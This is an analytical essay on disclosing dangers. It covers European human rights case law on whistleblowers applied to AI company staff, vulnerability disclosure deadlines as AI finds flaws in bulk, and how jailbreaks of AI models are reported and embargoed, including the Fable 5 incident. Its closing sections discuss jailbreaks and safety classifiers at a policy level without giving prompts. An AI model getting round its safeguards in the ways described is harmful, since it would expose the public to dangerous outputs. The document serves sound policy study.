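The Court considers the combined effect of all the consequences a person faces for a disclosure, including civil ones. Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in labour law, and a criminal conviction is among the most serious interferences with free expression. Even a small criminal fine can be disproportionate, because a conviction deters other people from speaking. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), a man had reported a former colleague's alleged corruption to that colleague's superiors. The national courts ordered him to pay damages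 for defamation, and the authorities seized his flat and car. The Court found this disproportionate, partly because he had used a confidential internal channel.

### Halet v. Luxembourg

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PwC, an accounting firm that prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance tax agreements for them from the authorities. A colleague, identified in the judgment as A.D., had copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents just before leaving the firm in 2010 and later gave them to a journalist. After a television programme used some of them in May 2012, Halet offered the journalist more documents. That autumn he handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. In November 2014 a consortium of journalists put these online with the documents A.D. had copied, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks.

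PwC dismissed Halet, and a criminal court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine for offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy. The Court of Appeal removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. Under the Guja criteria, it accepted that the documents were authentic, that Halet had acted in good faith, that the media were the only realistic way to raise the alarm, and that corporate taxation was a matter of public interest. But it thought that his documents added nothing essential or new to what A.D. had already revealed, and that the damage to PwC outweighed their value.

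In 2021 a Chamber of seven judges in Strasbourg agreed with the Court of Appeal by five votes to two. It found that the national courts had struck a fair balance and the fine was too mild to deter anyone. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and ruled the other way by twelve votes to five.

The Grand Chamber found that Halet could go directly to the media. It reasoned that PwC's tax work was legal and was the firm's normal business, so his superiors had no wrongdoing to stop and telling them would have achieved nothing. In weighing the public interest, it rejected the idea that a disclosure must contain something new, because people may have to raise an alarm several times before the authorities act. The Court of Appeal had held it against Halet that he chose the tax returns of well-known companies. The Grand Chamber thought this choice was useful, because ordinary taxpayers can understand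 a tax return more easily than a complex financial structure.

The Grand Chamber also found that the Court of Appeal had assessed the harm badly. The Court of Appeal had asserted that the damage to PwC outweighed the public interest without explaining how large the damage was, and had left out the harm to PwC's clients and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy. The Grand Chamber therefore did the weighing itself. It accepted that PwC's reputation had suffered, but saw no lasting damage and noted that the firm's turnover had grown after a difficult year. It concluded that the value of the disclosure outweighed all the harms together and that the conviction was disproportionate. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

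In a joint opinion, four of the five dissenting judges objected most strongly to protecting disclosures that merely spark a debate. Almost anything could spark one, they argued, including a politician's bank balance or a leader's health, and the people who have to keep such secrets would no longer be sure of their legal position. They also thought it unfair to apply refined criteria to national courts that had faithfully followed the old ones. And they found it surprising that the majority had counted so many harms against the disclosure and still decided for Halet. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected extending protection to matters of debate.

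The dissenters have a point. The majority explained at length why the tax returns were of public interest, but said little about why that interest outweighed the harm from the theft and the breach of professional secrecy. A reader can learn from *Halet* which factors the Court weighs, but not how to predict the outcome of a case.

### Cases about secret or hazardous information

None of these cases involved instructions for causing harm. The closest in subject is *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992). The applicant was an aeronautical engineer and air force captain in charge of a guided missile project. In 1983 he sold a private company a technical study of guided missiles that he had written. A military court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for disclosing military secrets.

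Experts at his appeal found that the company's study described a different missile and used a different method from his air force report, although some technical knowledge had inevitably passed from one to the other. Some of the components and theory appeared in non-secret manuals, and both studies contained errors in their aerodynamic data. The appeal court cleared him of passing on specific elements of the air force project and convicted him only of disclosing general information about the missile, which it judged to be of minor importance. It reduced his sentence to a suspended term of five months.

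The Court found no breach of Article 10, but it did find that his trial had been unfair. It reasoned that revealing a state's interest in a weapon, along with technical knowledge that may indicate its progress, can do considerable damage to national security. It also held that an officer in charge of the project had a special duty of discretion. The harm the Court described is close to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A finder who removes the method from a weapons-related disclosure may still be punishable if the remaining facts reveal how far the work has progressed.

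*Hadjianastassiou* is a weaker precedent for punishing someone who warns the public. The captain sold his study to an arms manufacturer, and he did not claim to be exposing a danger or misconduct. The judgment also came 16 years before *Guja* set out the six criteria, so the Court did not apply them.

In *Grand Chamber Judgment in Case of Stoll v. Switzerland* (2008), Voorhoof describes a journalist who obtained a confidential paper by the Swiss ambassador to the United States on strategy for negotiations over unclaimed assets of Holocaust victims. A Swiss court fined him 800 francs for publishing extracts. A Chamber found a violation by four votes to three, but the Grand Chamber reversed this by twelve to five. It accepted that the subject was of public interest, but found that the leak could have harmed the negotiations and the discretion that diplomacy needs, and that the articles were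 sensationalist and likely to mislead readers.

The five dissenters called the ruling a dangerous departure from the Court's case law. Voorhoof contrasts it with a 2006 declaration in which four international representatives on free expression held that journalists should not be liable for publishing secrets they had not obtained wrongfully. Under *Stoll*, exaggerating an AI evaluation result could weaken a discloser's claim to protection even if the result is important.

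The chemist in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) is the Court's applicant whose position most resembles that of an AI safety researcher. According to the judgment, he was a senior researcher at a largely private chemical factory that stored an unused by-product of rubber production. Between 2006 and 2010 he repeatedly told management that it was handling this waste badly. In April 2010 he told a newspaper that 1,000 tons of it could ignite at any moment. He also complained about low pay, favouritism and the factory's failure to adopt his proposal for turning the waste into paint.

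The factory dismissed him without notice. Its internal rules treated production capacity, experiments and the storage of raw materials as commercial secrets, and the Armenian courts upheld the dismissal because his interview had touched on these subjects. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation. The Armenian courts had not considered whether the public's interest in environmental dangers outweighed his duty of loyalty. They had not examined his motive, his earlier warnings, the damage to the factory or the possibility of a milder penalty. They also had not explained how his statements could be commercial secrets when the factory had called them false.

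He received €4,500 for non-financial harm but nothing for lost salary. According to news articles he submitted, in 2017 an explosion and fire occurred in a part of the factory where the by-product had been stored.

The chemist had argued that he was a whistleblower, but the European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether he was. It relied instead on the general right to free expression, an approach that Miñarro Yanini (2025), in *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities*, calls "a solution, but not the appropriate one". The judgment establishes that a court cannot uphold such a dismissal merely by pointing to a confidentiality rule, but the Court did not say that the chemist was right to speak to the newspaper.

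### Applying the test to an AI company's employee

Consider again the employee who knows of an alarming internal evaluation result that her employer has not published. Suppose she works in a country bound by the Convention and can copy two files. One is a memo showing that managers knew of the result and still told customers that the model had passed its safety tests. The other contains transcripts of the evaluation, with the prompts and the dangerous answers. The table shows how the criteria could plausibly apply to each file.

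| Criterion | The memo | The transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Managers or a regulator first, and the press if those routes are ineffective or she risks retaliation | Only a body that can assess them safely |
| Authenticity | She should check that the memo is genuine and still accurate | They could help an expert confirm the result |
| Good faith | A sale or a grudge would count against her | The same, and publishing them needlessly could cast doubt on her motive |
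| Public interest | High, because customers relied on a misleading claim | Low for most readers, who cannot use the details to judge the company |
| Detriment | Mostly to the company's reputation and business | Possible harm to the public if someone follows the method |
| Sanction | Dismissal or prosecution would be hard to justify | A court could more easily accept a penalty |

The difference comes largely from paragraph 136 of *Halet*. If the company says that it keeps both files secret for public safety, a court should ask whether that is true of each file. Keeping the transcripts secret plausibly protects people from an attack, while keeping the memo secret mainly protects the company from its customers and regulators. Under *Stoll*, a state that cited public safety to defend punishing someone for disclosing the memo would have to show that suppressing it was necessary.

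National courts can separate files in this way. In the LuxLeaks case, the Luxembourg courts eventually acquitted A.D. over the tax documents he had given to the journalist. His conviction for taking internal training documents on the same occasion stood, although the court suspended the sentencing. An employee who copies an entire folder because some of it is important may therefore be protected for only part of what she took.

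The memo would be weaker evidence if it showed only a disagreement. Suppose managers had considered the result, added safeguards and decided in good faith that the remaining risk was acceptable, while some of their researchers thought it too high. The managers' conduct would be neither unlawful nor clearly reprehensible. A disclosure might still contribute to a debate about whether the decision endangers the public, but in *Halet* that is the weakest ground for protection. When the Court introduced this ground, it referred to the functioning of public authorities. It then said that information about private companies can also be of public interest, but did not explain how far a debate about a company's lawful decisions would justify a leak.

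It is also uncertain whether the employee must report internally first. An AI company's business is to build and release models, so she could argue that a dangerous release concerns the very essence of its activity and that she may bypass her managers. Halet succeeded with a similar argument, but PwC had no reason to change a lawful and profitable service because he disliked it. An AI developer with a safety team and a published promise to act on dangerous results does have a reason to act on an internal report. Unless she has evidence that management already knows and will not act, or is likely to retaliate, she would be safer reporting internally first and keeping a record. The Armenian courts should have considered the chemist's repeated written warnings, among other facts.

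If she discloses outside the company, she can give different recipients different material. A regulator with technical staff may need the transcripts to establish that the danger is real, while a journalist can report that the company misled its customers without seeing any prompts. Limiting what each recipient gets would reduce the detriment and also help show her good faith, since the Court considers whom a whistleblower chose to tell.

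### Limits of the test

Courts use the criteria to judge whether a punishment was justified after someone has spoken, so they offer only indirect guidance to a person deciding whether to speak. Orders that forbid publication in advance raise separate questions. A ruling can also take many years. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and won in 2023, while the chemist waited 14 years after his dismissal. Winning may not restore a career either. Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed Guja a second time after his victory, and in 2018 the Court found another violation.

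The Convention binds states, not companies. An employee cannot sue an AI developer in Strasbourg, but she can complain there, as the chemist did, that her country's courts failed to protect her. This helps only people within the jurisdiction of a state that has joined the Convention. The United States has not, so a researcher fired in California has to rely on American law, while a colleague in the same company's Dublin office could eventually take a case to Strasbourg. European Union and American whistleblower laws have their own rules about who may report what to whom.

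The Court gives the criteria no numerical weights, and experienced judges can disagree when they apply them to the same facts, as they did in *Halet*. This flexibility allows for unusual cases, but an employee cannot work out her chances in advance. The test also doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disclosure is to help an attacker. A court can hear expert evidence on that question, but the case law provides no method for comparing a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe with the certain benefit of exposing a false safety claim.

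The whistleblower rules fit outside researchers poorly. The rules exist because employees owe their employer loyalty and depend on it for a living. Someone who finds a jailbreak as an ordinary customer has neither tie to the developer, even if the usage policy prohibits the testing. In *Medžlis Islamske Zajednice Brčko and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017), four organisations had made accusations about a radio station employee. They owed the station no duty of loyalty, and the Court did not ask whether they could have used another channel. It still expected them to verify their factual claims, and it found no violation when the national courts held them liable for defamation.

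A researcher who falls outside the whistleblower rules still has the general protection of Article 10. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations of Article 10 in several cases that it did not regard as whistleblowing. For example, it ruled in favour of a Latvian university department head who lost his job after criticising the management in emails to the rector. But a state could also rely on the usual exceptions to Article 10. If a researcher published a working method for making a weapon, the state could cite public safety even though she owed the developer no loyalty.

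Contracted evaluators fall between employees and outsiders. The European Court of Human Rights looks at the actual working relationship rather than legal employment status. An evaluator who works inside a developer for several weeks, has signed a confidentiality agreement and depends on the contract for income resembles an employee in the respects that matter to the Court. A researcher who has agreed to confidentiality only to take part in a bug bounty has a weaker case, because she may not depend on the company for her living.

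## How security researchers time the disclosure of vulnerabilities

Coordinated disclosure guides a finder before publication, unlike the Guja criteria. Security researchers usually give the vendor (the company or project that makes the flawed software) a set number of days to release a fix. This deadline is a compromise, and several organisations shortened it in 2026 because AI models had begun to find flaws in bulk.

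### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

Supporters of secrecy argued that publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers. Supporters of full disclosure replied that attackers may already know of the flaw, and that vendors delay repairs when there is no public scrutiny. Some vendors also retaliated against people who reported flaws. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, recalls that well-meaning researchers often faced legal threats or prosecution, and credits the full disclosure movement with showing the industry how counterproductive this was. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, describes coordinated disclosure as a trade in which the researcher shares an insight and keeps it confidential for a while, and the vendor responds promptly, gives credit and does not retaliate.

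The trade still needed a time limit, and in October 2000 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, set one. It announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws, that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology quoted a critic, Paller, who thought the delay helped attackers because they did not need 45 days, though he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

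CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues against both setting a limit shorter than 45 days and waiting indefinitely for a fix. A shorter limit would not help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Waiting indefinitely would not keep flaws secret, because people who find them often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

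Anthropic's first report to Mozilla shows how the process starts. Claude had found a bug in Mozilla's Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, one researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine running the latest version, and two colleagues then confirmed it. They filed a report in Mozilla's issue tracker with a description and a proposed patch, which Claude had written and the team had checked. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one.

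Next the vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. Both sides keep the flaw secret during this period, which is called the embargo. How the embargo ends depends on the finder's policy. From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and then waited another 30 days so that users could install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. The published flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that administrators use to check whether they are affected.

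If the vendor does not reply, the finder can publish after giving notice or ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, tries to reach the vendor itself, and starts planning publication 45 days after its first attempt. Project Zero publishes at its deadline even if no fix exists. If a vendor replies that it will not fix the problem, Project Zero (2019) publishes without waiting for the deadline, reasoning that there is no need to keep something secret if the vendor does not consider it a vulnerability. The team says vendors now assess its reports more carefully before rejecting them.

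### Two deadlines compared

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its rule with a simpler one, which *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls "Full 90". The team now publishes vulnerability details 90 days after the report, regardless of when or whether the vendor releases a patch. It will shorten the 90-day period in two steps.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
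| Attackers already exploit the flaw | Probably sooner, with no fixed number | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| The fix is unusually hard | Later, for example if a standard has to change | Rare exceptions, such as 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |
| Vendor wants a different date | Negotiable | Earlier on request; no more 14-day grace period |

The new rule changes what a vendor gains by hurrying. Under the old rule, if a vendor released its patch on day 83, its users had 30 days before the details came out. Under the new rule, they have seven. If the vendor releases the patch on day 47, they have 43, so each day the vendor saves gives users one more day before the details come out.

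Silvanovich gives two reasons for dropping the separate 30 days. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gave users a false sense of safety. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counted as fixed.

### What a deadline does to a vendor

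A vendor pays for a patch, but its users bear most of the harm from an attack, so the vendor loses little by delaying while the flaw is secret. A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to act, because if the flaw is published before a patch is ready, customers will know that the vendor left them exposed.

Project Zero's history suggests that deadlines work. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Since it introduced a 14-day grace period in 2015, vendors had fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the grace period. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Vendors may also pay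 less attention to a lone researcher who sets the same deadline than they do to Google.

Some of the speed also comes from delaying other work. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fixed its bugs ahead of bugs reported without a deadline. Vendors it consulted about the 2026 policy warned that this could happen even when the other bugs were more severe, and that a vendor might stop trying to meet a deadline it found impossible. The team is therefore shortening the period gradually.

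#### Evidence on patches and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to try to separate the effect of disclosure on patching speed from other influences on vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor's daily chance of patching were constant and the average remaining wait were 50 days, disclosure would cut it to about 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so part of the estimated effect could reflect differences that the model missed.

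Faster patches do little good if disclosure causes more attacks than it prevents. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set up to attract and record intruders. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw caused attacks to spike and then decline, while releasing one for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The spike suggests that attackers were learning about flaws from patches two decades before AI made it easy. Honeypots mostly record indiscriminate attacks, though, so the study provides little evidence about intruders who save a secret flaw for one valuable target.

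In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) had already raised the more basic question of whether looking for flaws does more good than harm. Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if someone malicious would otherwise have found it, but announcing it endangers everyone who is slow to install the patch. The search is still worthwhile if it noticeably reduces the number of flaws that remain. Rescorla used a US government database to check whether discoveries in a given program become less frequent as it ages, and could not rule out that they continued at a constant rate for years. On that evidence, he saw no reason to believe that disclosure reduced the total harm from intrusions.

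Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline in vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. The decline was slow, and flaws present when the study period began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Separately, Rescorla's argument is weaker now because it works best when two people rarely find the same flaw, and AI has made such duplicate discoveries much more common.

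### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Anthropic has used its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. It decided not to offer Mythos Preview for general use. At launch, the company said that under 1% of the potential bugs had been fully patched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, including 3,225 without this outside review, to 680 projects, which had patched 629.

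That is about 12% of the reported flaws and under 2% of the candidates. The share should rise, since some of the reports were recent and some may have been wrong. But the backlog is now in checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and a deadline doesn't shorten the checking.

#### The maintainers' debate

Open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid, began to question embargoes in the spring. In an April post to a security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied that he was increasingly doing so already. He argued that embargoes now harm security, because users stay exposed while the people who know about a flaw wait.

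In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed making this a rule. He wrote that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is almost by definition not secret. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes researchers running the same tools on the same code and sending the same bugs to the kernel's private security list.

Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone *could* find is different from one that people know about, and that publishing it at once draws the attention of a much larger audience. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and it is a serious objection where few people have looked. Stanley relayed a related argument from colleagues that running a model takes time and money, so saying that someone else could repeat the search amounts to saying that anyone can find anything with enough of both.

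Another reporter, ROI AI (2026), disputed the premise. He had sent about a dozen issues to OpenStack, a cloud software project for which Stanley coordinates reports, and said Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. He added that he would not have reported one serious flaw had he known the project would make it public. A project that drops embargoes can therefore lose some reports, although if Torvalds is right, someone else will probably report the same flaws.

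Secrecy also makes more work for volunteers. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that during an embargo a project cannot use its public code repository, automatic tests or outside reviewers, and must track who knows what about each bug. Stanley's team was so overloaded that flaws were leaking by accident.

#### New rules for open-source projects

Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, but not to post the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger it. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that under the latest revision, the fix goes to the public mailing lists and the reproducer goes privately to the maintainers. For other bugs, developers may normally hold back a finished fix for at most seven days. This period starts when the release process does,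 so it is not directly comparable with Project Zero's, which starts with the report.

Withholding the reproducer protects users only if attackers cannot recreate it from the fix. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes a case where they probably could. He proposed a public fix for a flaw in cohttp, a web library, and within minutes his server received probes matching the bug. His own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough description. One incident does not establish how often this happens, but it casts doubt on the idea that a rough description is harmless. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and date of each report within about a week. Willis (2025) argued that this would not help attackers, because the team withheld all technical details. The notices are vaguer than the description Madhavapeddy gave his agents, but they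 are probably more useful now to an attacker with a capable model than they were in 2025.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and to keep only the worse ones private. Bressers supports this policy but admits that his predictions about its effects are speculation.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

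AI companies that find flaws in other people's software disagree about deadlines, and OpenAI sets none. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) justified this by predicting that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or not diligent, or if it considers publication essential to the public interest. A vendor therefore knows that OpenAI might publish without its consent, but not when, so it has less reason to hurry than it would under a deadline.

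Anthropic used a 90-day deadline and is shortening it. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for everything else. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. It will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, whereas Project Zero no longer waits. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

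Anthropic therefore publishes severe flaws soonest, because it wants maintainers to fix the worst ones first. The curl project publishes mild flaws soonest, because its developers want to spend less effort on secrecy where a leak would do little harm. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for timing, because it does not affect how likely attackers are to find a bug.

A deadline also has to be credible. Within weeks of the launch of Anthropic's public dashboard, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit and were still unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline, which was three times as long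 as the new one. The extension may have protected users of unpatched software, but maintainers who saw the first deadline pass without disclosure have less reason to believe the next one.

### Does a 90-day embargo still make sense?

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile finds the flaw. Suppose that each week there is a fixed chance that someone else finds it. With two invented values for that chance, the probability that the secret is gone grows like this:

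| Weekly chance of rediscovery | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 62% | 94% |

If the chance that someone else finds the vulnerability is 1% a week, waiting 90 days is a tolerable risk when the vendor needs that long to fix it. At 20% a week, someone else will almost certainly have found it by then. The table overstates the danger, though, because that person may be another researcher who also reports it.

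Shortening the deadline helps only if the fix comes sooner. If a maintainer needs 60 days regardless of the deadline, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to attackers who had not found it and leaves users exposed for a month. A company with a paid security team can respond to a tighter deadline by reassigning staff, but a volunteer with a hundred reports may be unable to work faster. Bressers reminds maintainers that they supply their software "as is" and have no obligation to fix it. For volunteer projects, a tested patch attached to the report probably helps more than a threat to publish.

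How the flaw was found also matters. If a public model found it after a simple request, the kernel developers' assumption that others have it too is sensible, and a finished fix should go out immediately. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret for longer, but not indefinitely. Valsorda expected open models to catch up within one to three months, which is about as long as the embargo. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) maintains that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Even so, 90 days is hard to defend as a default for flaws that public models can find, though it remains reasonable as an exception when the repair takes that long.

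### What the method depends on

Coordinated disclosure needs a vendor the finder can identify and reach. Even then, reporting the flaw to one vendor may not get the fix to users. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which, for example, a chip maker has fixed its driver but the companies that build phones with the chip have not yet passed the fix on. Project Zero started announcing its reports early partly to alert such companies.

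There also has to be a fix. Anthropic negotiates a separate timetable for flaws in internet standards and critical infrastructure, and CERT/CC allows more time when a standard has to change. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are an extreme case, because fixing them means replacing the cryptography. Silvanovich urges vendors to prepare other protections, such as a way to temporarily switch off the affected feature, because attackers may find a flaw before a patch exists.

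Finally, users have to install the fix. Automatic updates can get a browser patch to most users quickly, but a patch for a hospital device may go uninstalled for years. This condition fails most clearly for open-weight models, because anyone who wants to misuse one can keep the old copy.

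## Disclosing jailbreaks of AI models

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can start as she would with a software flaw, by reporting it privately and giving the developer time to respond. The later steps are harder because coordinated disclosure depends on a fix eventually making the details fairly safe to publish, and fixes for jailbreaks often do this only partly.

### Why jailbreaks differ from software flaws

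Developers often respond to a jailbreak by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 incident stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A stricter classifier would stop more jailbreaks but frustrate more customers, so the developer has to decide how strict to make it.

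No AI model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse and can only approximate the boundary, so it will fail to refuse some harmful requests. Good defences can still make those requests hard to find. In January 2026, according to CNAS, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

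An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" has no obvious end, because a jailbreak prompt can still help attackers find a variant after the company has responded.

The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. Each company has to build a defence for its own model and filters, so publishing after the first company's fix could expose the rest. Many products also run on another company's model, and the finder may not know which one.

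The severity of a jailbreak depends on what the model outputs once its safeguards fail. A prompt that was harmless when someone published it could become dangerous a year later if it still worked on a more capable model.

With an open-weight model, a private report can improve only the next version, and there is no date after which publishing becomes safer.

### Which companies accept reports

Few AI companies say publicly what they will do with a jailbreak report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them as valid reports. By contrast, all nine that mentioned AI flaws exposing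 data accepted them.

A company whose policy does not mention AI may still act on a report. Piao and colleagues count 115 such companies, including Cursor, a coding-tool maker that has fixed AI flaws its policy does not cover. They could not see the rules of private programmes, and their data end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks. Their figures are better evidence of how little guidance finders had than of how many reports companies turned away.

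Google is one of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues consider most supportive of AI reports, yet it excludes jailbreaks. One reason it gives is that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session", whereas an ordinary security flaw might let an attacker read someone else's data. The other is that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the model merely produces something offensive for the person who asked, but it is much weaker if the model explains how to make a weapon, because the victims would be outside the session.

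According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that it prefers people to use the reporting tools built into its products. The researchers dispute the first point because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. When they tried the tools, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a method or any assurance of a reply. OpenAI similarly excludes model problems from its general bug bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly". Companies have good reason not to promise a difficult fix within 90 days, but they can still read the report.

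### Confidential and open programmes

The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks vary with the subject.

| Channel | Who may report | Payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Researchers it accepts | A bounty | Nothing about the finding without consent |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Researchers it accepts | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that she takes part |
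| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The jailbreak, once she and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |

The nondisclosure agreement for Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bars participants from revealing a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, and from saying which models they tested. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide how much a report is worth. OpenAI's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, are just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." It is unclear whether a participant in either programme may warn a third company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

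Anthropic is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. In its general bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks people to report them by email in enough detail to reproduce. It also supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities once it has confirmed the timing in writing, and offers a safe harbour. But Anthropic does not say whether these promises cover jailbreaks, which are out of scope, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

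The companies have sound reasons for some of this secrecy. If a researcher published a jailbreak before the company fixed it, anyone could use it. Anthropic also gives participants a set of harmful biological questions to test, and a leak would spread the questions and spoil the test. These reasons justify keeping prompts, answers and questions confidential, but they don't justify barring a researcher from saying, after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak and that the company took four months to stop it.

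Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They attribute the openness of the cyber programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government had suspended Fable 5. The cyber programme may also be more open because software owners can patch many of the flaws that a cyber jailbreak reveals, while biological answers stay dangerous after the model stops giving them. But that would be a reason to withhold the biological answers permanently, and the researcher could still describe her finding in general terms.

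Strict terms also drive some finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

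### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

US officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak before anyone had agreed on how to judge its severity. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, two days after the model's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

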